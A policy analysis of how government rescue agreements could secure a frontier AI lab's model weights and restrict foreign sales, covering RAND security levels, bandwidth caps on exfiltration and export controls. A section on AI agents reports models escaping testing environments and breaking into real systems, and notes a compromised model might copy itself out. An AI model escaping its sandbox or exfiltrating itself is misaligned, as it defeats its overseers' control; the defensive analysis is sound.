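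Officials also consider how much damage an undetected breach could do. Newman acknowledged that the government expects some minor noncompliance with every agreement it signs, but it would not take that chance with an app that had 170 million American users.

Officials can combine an agreement with separation, as they did with Google's cable. They accepted detailed conditions for the other routes but insisted on keeping Hong Kong off the network. Google had a large American business to protect, and inspectors can check where a cable comes ashore.

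A rescued American lab would probably be easier to trust than ByteDance, unless it had a hostile foreign owner, and its promises about model weights might be easier to check than TikTok's promises about its algorithm. But Newman also said he had found it especially hard to reach an acceptable agreement when the company was in a rapidly evolving industry, the harm could come about in several ways, and the protective measures would have to last forever. All three conditions would apply to an AI lab.

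## Could the same clauses protect model weights?

Lawyers could easily adapt most of these clauses to an AI lab, since a list of approved people can control access to a file much as it does to a cable station. It would be harder to decide how strong the lab's defences must be. Google's cable agreement requires "practicable measures" in line with industry standards, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights of a lab that met ordinary industry standards. An agreement with a lab would need to specify the kind of attacker the lab must defend against, and AI security researchers already have a scale for this.

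### RAND's five security levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff from leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, listed the ways someone might steal a model, and estimated how feasible each method was for each group. A summary with the same title by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods.

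Each security level (SL) corresponds to one group of attackers.

| Level | Attackers that the lab's defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

At SL1 and SL2, the lab mainly has to keep out strangers who would give up and try another target. At SL3, it also has to limit what its own staff can do, because an attacker may be an employee with a valid password. RAND's measures for that level include interfaces that let people use a model but not copy it. At SL4, the lab has to withstand attackers with the staff and patience of a state, and at SL5, a state that badly wants this particular model.

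*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

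A rescue agreement negotiated over a weekend therefore can't require SL5 by the following month. It could require a lower level immediately and set dates for the rest, with the lab buying land and ordering equipment early.

RAND's figures are for models that are now old, but they show roughly how much a thief would save by stealing a model's weights instead of training it. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

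### What labs say about their security in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to security, alignment and related work, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue.

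*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The delay suggests that Anthropic did not yet consider its defences good enough for the next model, but outsiders can't judge from it how good they are. Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier. A lab that needed rescuing would find it much harder to postpone its next product and move its engineers to security.

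Other labs are hard to compare with Anthropic or with each other. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a second RAND study, found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different standards and set different thresholds for adding protection. It also cites former employees of leading labs who described a lax approach to security. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to confine the weights to data centres.

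Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows some interest in the goal but not that either company is close to it. Labs have good reason to keep the details of their security private, because a public list of weaknesses would help a thief. Officials planning a rescue would probably need a confidential assessment of which level the lab had reached before they wrote the terms.

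### Translating the clauses

Mitch and colleagues distinguish between prescriptive standards, which specify what a company must do, and outcome-based standards, which specify a result and leave the method to the company. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights is prescriptive, and an auditor can check compliance from records. A requirement that no foreign state be able to steal the weights is outcome-based, and someone has to test it by attacking the lab.

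Several experts interviewed by Mitch and colleagues considered prescriptive rules too rigid, and one warned that companies treat them as boxes to tick. Outcome standards adapt better to new threats, but regulators must judge whether a company's plan is adequate, which takes more staff and leaves more room for dispute. A lab agreement would need both. No government has signed such an agreement with a lab, so the following table is an inference from the existing agreements and the SL5 draft.

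| Clause | Version for a lab | Prescriptive rule | Outcome to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected assets | Final weights, checkpoints, fine-tuned and compressed copies, and the keys that unlock them | The lab keeps an inventory of every copy | A search finds no copies missing from the inventory |
| Authorised persons | Approved individuals, with two needed for any operation that copies weights | Names match the system's permissions | One dishonest employee cannot take the weights |
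| Segregated networks | A separate network for weights that runs only approved software | The layout matches the approved plan | An attacker in the office network cannot cross over |
| Approved locations | Named buildings, with approval for each move | Every copy is where the inventory puts it | An intruder cannot get to the machines |
| Vendor approval | Approved chip suppliers, cloud companies and repair firms | No unapproved vendor has access | The equipment protects the weights as promised |
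| Incident reporting | Notice of suspected as well as confirmed theft | Reports arrive on time | The lab notices a staged theft |

**Protected assets.** A definition that covered only the finished model would leave out most of the copies. During training, a lab regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may be almost as useful as the final version. Later the lab makes fine-tuned copies, which are trained further for a particular purpose, and compressed copies, which take less computing power to run. A safer definition would cover any file that someone could use to run the model or a close variant of it.

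The SL5 draft lets each lab designate which of its models need the highest protection. In a rescue, the monitoring agencies should approve that list, because the lab would save money by leaving models off it.

The draft also covers research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model. This is sensible, but a later RAND report points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. An engineer can remember a training method but not a trillion numbers. Know-how probably needs its own, weaker clause, or the lab will constantly breach the strict one.

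**Authorised persons.** Most people who work with a model only need to send it questions or run approved experiments on it, not read the whole file of weights. Google's agreement defines access as the ability to do something, so under that definition the lab would have to remove the ability to copy the weights from everyone except authorised persons, even those who had never used it.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. But the draft doesn't settle whether a private company, without the government's information, can vet people well enough against a foreign intelligence service.

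The government could help by granting security clearances to lab employees. But according to Mitch and colleagues, only US citizens qualify, and AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. A lab could instead submit employees' names to a federal agency, which would check them against its databases and mark each as pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist, and the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A database check would be less useful against an employee with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service recruited after the lab had hired them.

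**Segregated networks.** The SL5 draft puts the weights in "enclaves", small networks that run only software the lab has tested and digitally signed. The enclaves sit inside a larger protected network that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers can try out new code in the larger network but not in an enclave.

This design suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research. The draft describes this as the design's primary use case and predicts that such research will account for a growing share of a frontier model's value. But a rescued lab would presumably need to sell access to its model over the internet, which it can't do from a network with no outside connection. Officials might have to accept a lower security level for the models that customers use and keep the strictest level for unreleased models. If the best released model is nearly as good as the unreleased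 ones, the strictest level wouldn't protect much.

**Approved locations.** Under the draft, each enclave stays in one building, and any transfer too large for its outgoing connection must travel on encrypted drives. Inspectors could verify this fairly easily. These limits might also prevent a lab from training one model across several distant data centres, which the draft acknowledges as an open problem.

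**Vendor approval.** Google had to name the makers of its main components, and a lab could do the same for its chips. But no vendor yet sells everything the SL5 draft calls for, including AI chips that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor for this, and commercial vendors don't design against physical attacks. The SL5 draft urges labs to negotiate with chipmakers early because new security features take years to develop.

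**Incident reporting.** The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a law requiring companies to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. An illustrative scheme from Mitch and colleagues allows 72 hours, and Nokia gives its suppliers 24 hours. A report is unlikely to arrive in time to stop a theft, but it lets officials look for the copy, warn other labs and prepare for how the thief might use the model. The shorter deadlines therefore seem more appropriate.

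### A rule that inspectors could check

Model weights are unusually large for a secret, which makes them harder to steal. A blueprint or chemical formula may fit in an email, but a frontier model may take up terabytes. If a lab limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, a thief needs a long time to get them out.

The time needed to steal a model's weights over a network is their size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The size in bits is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes used to store each one, times eight. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. To make the theft take a year, the lab would have to cap the connection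 at about a quarter of a megabit per second.

The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce this cap, so that an intruder who takes over the lab's software still can't raise it. Inspectors could check the rule without understanding AI, by confirming that every cable out of the enclave runs through that hardware and timing the transfer of a large test file. The agreement could also tie the cap to the size of the smallest protected model, because at 10 megabits per second an intruder could copy out a 20-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in under five hours.

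A nine-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft within that time. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out the lab's own traffic, which people would notice quickly. One who used a tenth of it would need about three months but might escape attention. The lab should therefore also measure its total outgoing data and compare it with the amount expected from its legitimate work.

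Selling access to the model makes the cap much less useful. Suppose the lab's customers receive a trillion tokens of answers a day. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so the answers come to four terabytes a day, or four times the size of the model. A connection just fast enough to carry them could also carry the weights out in about six hours. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the data that has to cross the boundary, and say that a lab needs other controls when it isn't.

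The lab could divide the customers among 40 sites, each with a copy of the model and a fortieth of the traffic. Stealing the model from one site would then take ten days. But an attacker who got into all 40 could take a different fortieth of the file from each and still finish in six hours. The cap therefore works best for unreleased models and for research, where fewer answers have to leave the site.

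A cap also does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, connecting a cable that bypasses the device, or stealing a copy from a site without a cap. It does not prevent an authorised transfer, such as a sale of the weights, or stop an engineer from leaving with the know-how.

### Where the translation fails

Even well-drafted versions of these clauses would run into four problems that a cable or a steel mill doesn't have.

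Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so neither a fine nor a forced sale would undo a theft. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently. A lab agreement should therefore focus more on preventing the first breach than CFIUS agreements usually do, and it should apply its milder penalties to lapses in precautions, before any weights leave the lab.

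Another problem is that labs often run their models on other companies' computers. To keep a model available to customers at all hours, a lab may place copies in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud providers. A technician at one of them may have physical access to the machine that holds the weights without knowing about the agreement. The lab could pass its obligations on by contract, as Nokia does with its suppliers. But a cloud provider is usually much larger than a supplier of repair staff, and a lab that needs a rescue has little power to dictate terms to it. The government could more reliably require the main cloud providers to sign the agreement themselves, as a condition of paying the lab's bills.

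Competitors can also imitate a model without access to its weights by training their own model on its answers to many questions, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually worse than the original but may be good enough, and competitors can get the answers through the normal service. The SL5 draft accounts for this by listing a model's outputs among the things to protect. It also suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. This is meant to save bandwidth, but it would presumably also give imitators less to learn from.

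An agreement could require the lab to identify its larger customers and to look for suspicious patterns of questions. The lab couldn't sensibly promise that nobody will learn from the answers, because many customers pay to do exactly that. Officials would do better to treat distillation as a risk the lab must reduce and report on, rather than as a breach.

### AI agents on the access list

The fourth problem is that AI agents, as well as people, now use a lab's systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The SL5 draft is written for a lab close to automating its research, where the models design and run experiments themselves. Google's access list requires each person's nationality, date of birth and passport details, which an agent doesn't have.

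If the access list covers only people, an engineer abroad whom the agencies have not approved might ask an AI agent in the United States to do something with the weights. The list wouldn't prevent this, because the engineer has no access under the usual reading and the agent isn't a person. The definition of access should include the ability to direct an agent that has it.

The agent may also do something nobody asked for. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped internal testing environments, and in some cases to have broken into real systems while pursuing a goal. Such an agent with access to weights is an insider threat much like a dishonest employee, except that the lab may be running thousands of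 copies of it.

Thiergart and colleagues make the same point, and add that a compromised model might try to copy itself out. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although they note that many defences against states would also help. Two of its general rules seem particularly relevant. Experiments that models write run in confined environments outside the enclaves, and the cap on outgoing data applies whoever sends it.

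An agreement could add some rules of its own, in the manner of the existing clauses for people:

- Each agent has its own identity in the lab's systems, so that logs show what it did, and a named employee answers for it.
- It gets only the permissions its task needs, even if the employee who started it has more.
- A new version of the underlying model counts as a new name on the list, and the lab has to test it before it gets the old version's access.
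- An agent cannot be one of the two parties who approve a copy of the weights.

The last rule matters because two-person approval relies on the two not making the same mistake or falling for the same trick, and two copies of one model may well do both. Copying weights should be rare enough for two people to approve each time, even if a lab's agents now do too much work for people to approve all of it.

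### How other industries enforce security

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States makes companies in other industries follow security rules. They say they reviewed seven systems, although their overview lists eight: those for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, sensitive defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though relatively few were current lab employees.

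They conclude that an effective system needs four elements: an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. If one is weak, compliance suffers. For example, the group that set reliability standards for the electricity grid had plenty of expertise but couldn't enforce its standards until Congress gave it the power to do so in 2005.

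Their evidence on verification is the most relevant to a lab. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, until audits of a sample in 2019 found some without basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The health department also relied on self-assessments, and discovered widespread noncompliance when it began to audit. CFIUS depends heavily on what companies report about themselves, so a lab agreement modelled on it could miss similar failures.

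The study then sketches four ways to improve security at AI labs, and ranks them.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for labs that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
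| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These rankings are judgements, and the researchers acknowledge that there was too little public data to determine which existing system produces the best security. The rankings are still plausible, because a lab can refuse to join an industry body or give up federal customers, which limits how strict the requirements under either approach can be.

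A rescue agreement doesn't fit any of the rows exactly. Like federal authorisation, it attaches conditions to something the lab wants, but a lab that can't pay its bills is much less likely to walk away, so officials could set standards closer to the mandatory ones. But the agreement would cover only one lab, and a thief who found its weights too hard to steal could target a competitor with a similar model. That is a reason to write terms that Congress could later extend to the whole industry.

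The study's mandatory scheme could supply some of those terms. It sets baseline rules at about SL3 and adds outcome standards at about SL3 and SL4, with the strictest duties for models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its version for federal customers raises the level to the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret or top secret data. For a rescued lab, SL3 at the start and SL4 by a fixed date looks like a defensible compromise, with SL5 for models whose theft would be especially dangerous.

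### Who could test a lab against a foreign state?

An ordinary third-party auditor could check most of the prescriptive rules, including the access list, the inventory and the cap on outgoing data. Testing whether a state could steal the weights requires a red team, a group that attacks the lab the way a state would.

The strongest candidates work for the government. Mitch and colleagues name the National Security Agency, the military services and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Some of these teams can use classified intelligence about how China or Russia operates. They can also stay longer. A CISA team once spent eight months assessing a single federal agency, whereas commercial engagements typically last two or three months.

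There are too few of these specialists, though. Military red teams have long had trouble finding and keeping staff, and CISA lost red team personnel in the government cuts of early 2025. A lab may also be reluctant to let government hackers into its network, for fear of exposing trade secrets or inviting more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a joint exercise in which the lab's defenders know about the attack and watch it. In a rescue, the agreement could require the lab to admit the testers. The lab could put a worthless file of the same size beside the real weights and ask the testers to get it out, so they wouldn't need to touch the weights themselves.

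The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic are not an obvious substitute. Johnson lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture and says they have "employee-like access" to the company's models, which should help them judge whether staff follow the safety rules. But METR is known mainly for measuring what models can do and SecureBio for its work on biological risks, and neither is an intelligence service.

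Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law requiring testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Ortutay reports that government agencies, or third parties they license, would do the testing. Anthropic's earlier proposal, as The Decoder describes it, includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a lab couldn't choose a lenient one. CFIUS lets the company nominate its own monitor, so a lab agreement could benefit from a similar system.

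It might work best for an assigned private auditor to check the prescriptive rules throughout the year, and for a red team led by the National Security Agency to attack the lab at longer intervals. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates models with the labs' cooperation, could turn the results into new requirements. Both the center and the red teams would need more staff for this.

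Even the best red team is much smaller than the attacker SL5 describes. If a few dozen people get the file out within eight months, the lab has clearly failed. If they don't, that is reasonable evidence that the lab meets SL3 and perhaps SL4, but weak evidence that it could stop 1,000 people with several years and a billion dollars.

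## Could an agreement limit sales of weights and compute to foreign buyers?

A lab that prevents theft of its weights can still sell them to a foreign buyer, and a lab short of money has a strong reason to. US export law restricts foreign sales of advanced chips in some detail, but since November 2026 its control list has had no category for model weights. An agreement could fill that gap, and much of the wording it would need already exists in chip rules and in contracts for data centres in the Gulf.

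### What the buyer gets

"Selling abroad" can mean at least five things, and the lab keeps much more control in some of them than in others.

| Transaction | What passes to the buyer | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or licensing weights | A copy of the model | No. A court can order the buyer to delete the copy, but nobody can be sure that no other copy exists |
| Hosting weights in a foreign data centre | Officially nothing, but the host's staff may be able to reach the machines | Yes, if nobody has copied the weights in the meantime |
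| Selling access over the internet | The model's answers | The lab can close the account, but the customer keeps the answers |
| Renting out computing power | The use of chips for a time | The lab can end the rental, but the customer keeps any model it trained |
| Reselling chips | The hardware | Rarely, although the seller can refuse repairs and updates |

A lab in trouble may have signed long contracts for more computing capacity than it can pay for, so it might start by selling spare compute. A customer who rents enough chips for long enough can train a powerful model of its own, though this risk is less obvious than the risk of selling weights.

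### The weight controls of 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, it issued the "AI diffusion rule", which put model weights on its export control list for the first time. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

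The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country. The law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the threshold was 10²⁶ training calculations and that the rule left out models whose weights anyone could download. The rule also covered weights that companies produced abroad with chips under American export controls, including fine-tuned and compressed versions.

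Close allies got easier terms. A company headquartered in one of the listed allied countries could receive weights without a licence, even at a site in a third country. The site had to meet specified security guidelines and could not be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

No company ever had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days to prepare for most of it and a year for the security guidelines. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau repealed it on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the category for weights among the parts removed.

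More general restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and foreign military intelligence, probably still apply to weights. But a lab no longer needs a licence under any published rule to sell its model to an ordinary company in, say, Brazil. The Commerce Department can still write to the lab and require it to get one, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### The order to Anthropic

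On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter.

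The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was apparently a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

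Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

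Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export, as long as the foreigner receives no code or technology. Mayer Brown points out that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau the power over remote access that the letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

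On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

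That settlement resembles a letter of assurance, although the reported terms include no security officer, outside monitor or deadlines. The episode also suggests requiring a rescued lab to show in advance that it can cut off one customer or country without shutting down the whole service, much as Google must be able to cut off its cable's traffic within 24 hours.

### The chip rule of November 2026

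The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that repealed the weight controls, also tightened the controls on computing power. Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad the advanced chips they could not legally import.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. A data centre that already served them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

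The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Running at a typical 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ calculations. A customer just under the threshold therefore can't train a very large model from scratch in a useful time, but it could run or fine-tune one.

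Data centres count together toward the threshold only if they are "linked", meaning that they share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to keep the computing they sell to customers from the restricted countries separate. A company could presumably stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals over several data centres that are not linked.

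The rule covers chips sent to overseas data centres, so it does not seem to stop a lab from renting computers in Virginia to a Chinese company. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for remote access but does not end it.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

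Chips that have already arrived are harder to deal with. In May 2026 the bureau told exporters that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a licence, and that this had been the law since 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But some exporters had apparently treated the non-enforcement of the diffusion rule as a chance to ship chips to these subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped, and that the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using them.

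Under the 2018 act, the maximum civil penalty for each export violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A lab that sold its weights for $500 million without a required licence could therefore owe $1 billion. Wilful violators also face criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million under this law over sales to Huawei, five times CFIUS's largest fine. But these penalties apply only where the law requires a licence, and most sales of weights now don't need one, so an agreement would need its own penalties.

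### The argument for selling widely

Many people in Washington want American AI companies to sell more abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. David Sacks, the adviser who ruled out a bailout, argued that countries that cannot buy from the United States will buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies. They would then build their systems around Chinese technology and be unlikely to switch. Foreign customers also help pay for the next generation of chips and models.

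The administration has applied this reasoning even to China. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would deny licences to export H200 chips there and began judging applications case by case, arguing that American leadership in AI benefits national security.

Supporters of limits answer that foreign militaries and spies can use the same products. In its November rule, the bureau lists weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation among the uses that worry it. A government can also relax a limit that turns out to be too strict, but it can't recall weights that a lab has sold.

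A rescue strengthens the arguments both for and against allowing foreign sales. Foreign revenue would reduce what taxpayers have to contribute, and a lab that can't sell abroad may need a second rescue. But taxpayers would also have paid to preserve a technology that the lab could then transfer to foreign buyers.

The argument for exports is much stronger for access to models over the internet than for weights. A foreign bank that uses an American model this way pays the lab, builds its products around the model and doesn't turn to a Chinese supplier, while the weights stay where they are. An agreement that left this business mostly alone and restricted only copies of the weights and large amounts of compute would preserve most of the benefits Sacks described.

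The June order, though, made this compromise harder for foreign customers to accept, because they saw an American model disappear overnight. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and said it showed that Europe needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. A government that fears another sudden cut-off has good reason to ask for its own copy of the weights, and selling a copy is the riskiest kind of sale. Predictable rules for access to models over the internet might therefore protect the weights too.

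### What an agreement could add

The most useful addition would be a requirement that the lab get government approval before each large foreign deal. Export law mostly sorts transactions by product, destination and type of user. An agreement could require the lab to submit the buyer's name, the buyer's owners, the location of the machines and the full contract. Officials could then judge each deal individually, as CFIUS does with investments.

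They could also keep a list of approved buyers. The list attached to Lutnick's letter of 26 June was a rough example, but it was less useful to customers because he could change it at any time. It would be better if buyers received notice and reasons before being removed, except in an emergency. The list would also have to be limited to large customers. Anthropic said the June order affected a model with hundreds of millions of users, and no agency could approve them one by one.

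The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, already includes terms on resale. A licence applicant must list the remote users it expects from China and seven other places, and describe how the data centre will screen its customers. It must also verify that cloud providers using the chips will not pass the weights of models trained on them to any user not listed on the licence, unless the bureau agrees. A lab agreement could borrow this wording almost unchanged.

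An agreement could also outlast the export rules, which have changed often, because the lab's contractual promises would remain in force unless both sides agreed to amend them. The government abandoned the diffusion rule four months after issuing it, and the order to Anthropic lasted 18 days. Another rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, applied for about six weeks in late 2025. The bureau then suspended it for a year while China relaxed some of its own export controls, according to *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

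This stability has limits because the contract would bind the lab, but officials could still approve any sale, including one they had promised to a foreign government in trade talks. The lab would also face restrictions that its competitors didn't, and might have to turn down a customer who then bought from a rival. That seems fair in exchange for public money, but officials should review the terms every few years.

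A contract may also be easier to defend in court than a general licensing law. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. A lab that accepted limits in return for a loan would presumably find it harder to object to them, though it might still try.

### Contracts in the Gulf

Private contracts already impose some of these terms. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had worked with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. G42 had promised to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also made a binding security agreement in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

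Microsoft told Reuters the following month that G42 would have to check its customers' identities and keep Chinese companies from using the technology to train models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. A later phase might have brought model weights to the Emirates. Smith said one way to protect them would be a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted area inside a data centre.

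This is a useful precedent for the wording but a less useful one for enforcement, because Microsoft would have to penalise a company it partly owned and wanted to do business with. In a rescue, the US government should have its own right to enforce the terms against the foreign buyer, or at least to make the lab enforce them.

The later deals gave governments a larger role. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, American companies would run data centres there, and the Emirates promised to align its rules with American ones to prevent technology from being diverted. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals depended on security and reporting requirements, which the department's announcement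 did not specify. The approvals show that a Gulf buyer will accept conditions to get chips, but they do not yet show that the conditions work.

### A draft clause

No government has written a clause like this for an AI lab. The following version combines terms from the chip rules, the Gulf contracts and Google's cable agreement.

1. The company may not give a foreign buyer a copy of any protected asset, or keep a copy outside the United States, until the monitoring agencies approve in writing. The request must name the buyer, its ultimate owner, the location and the purpose, and include the contract.
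2. The company may sell foreign buyers access to released models over the internet without approval, if it checks who its large customers are and can cut off any customer or country within 24 hours.
3. The company needs approval before it supplies a foreign buyer with advanced chips, or with more than 12 million TPP of computing power across all sites. If the buyer's ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, it needs approval for any amount.
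4. An approved buyer must agree not to resell, share or move what it receives, except as the approval allows, and must admit inspectors.
5. The agencies decide within 30 days. Silence is not approval.
6. These duties bind the company's subsidiaries and continue if export law changes.

"Foreign buyer" would include foreign governments, any company whose ultimate parent is abroad, and anyone who buys on their behalf. The export rules already use the ultimate-parent test, which avoids the trouble that the undefined word "affiliate" causes in Google's agreement.

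**An allied government wants its own copy.** Suppose a close ally asks to run the lab's best model on its own servers, for its civil service and armed forces, so that Washington can't switch it off. The first paragraph of the clause requires approval for this. The diffusion rule would have put fairly light limits on an allied buyer, but current policy is unclear. The US government has not published its 2026 framework for advanced models, and it is an open question whether the framework prevents sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

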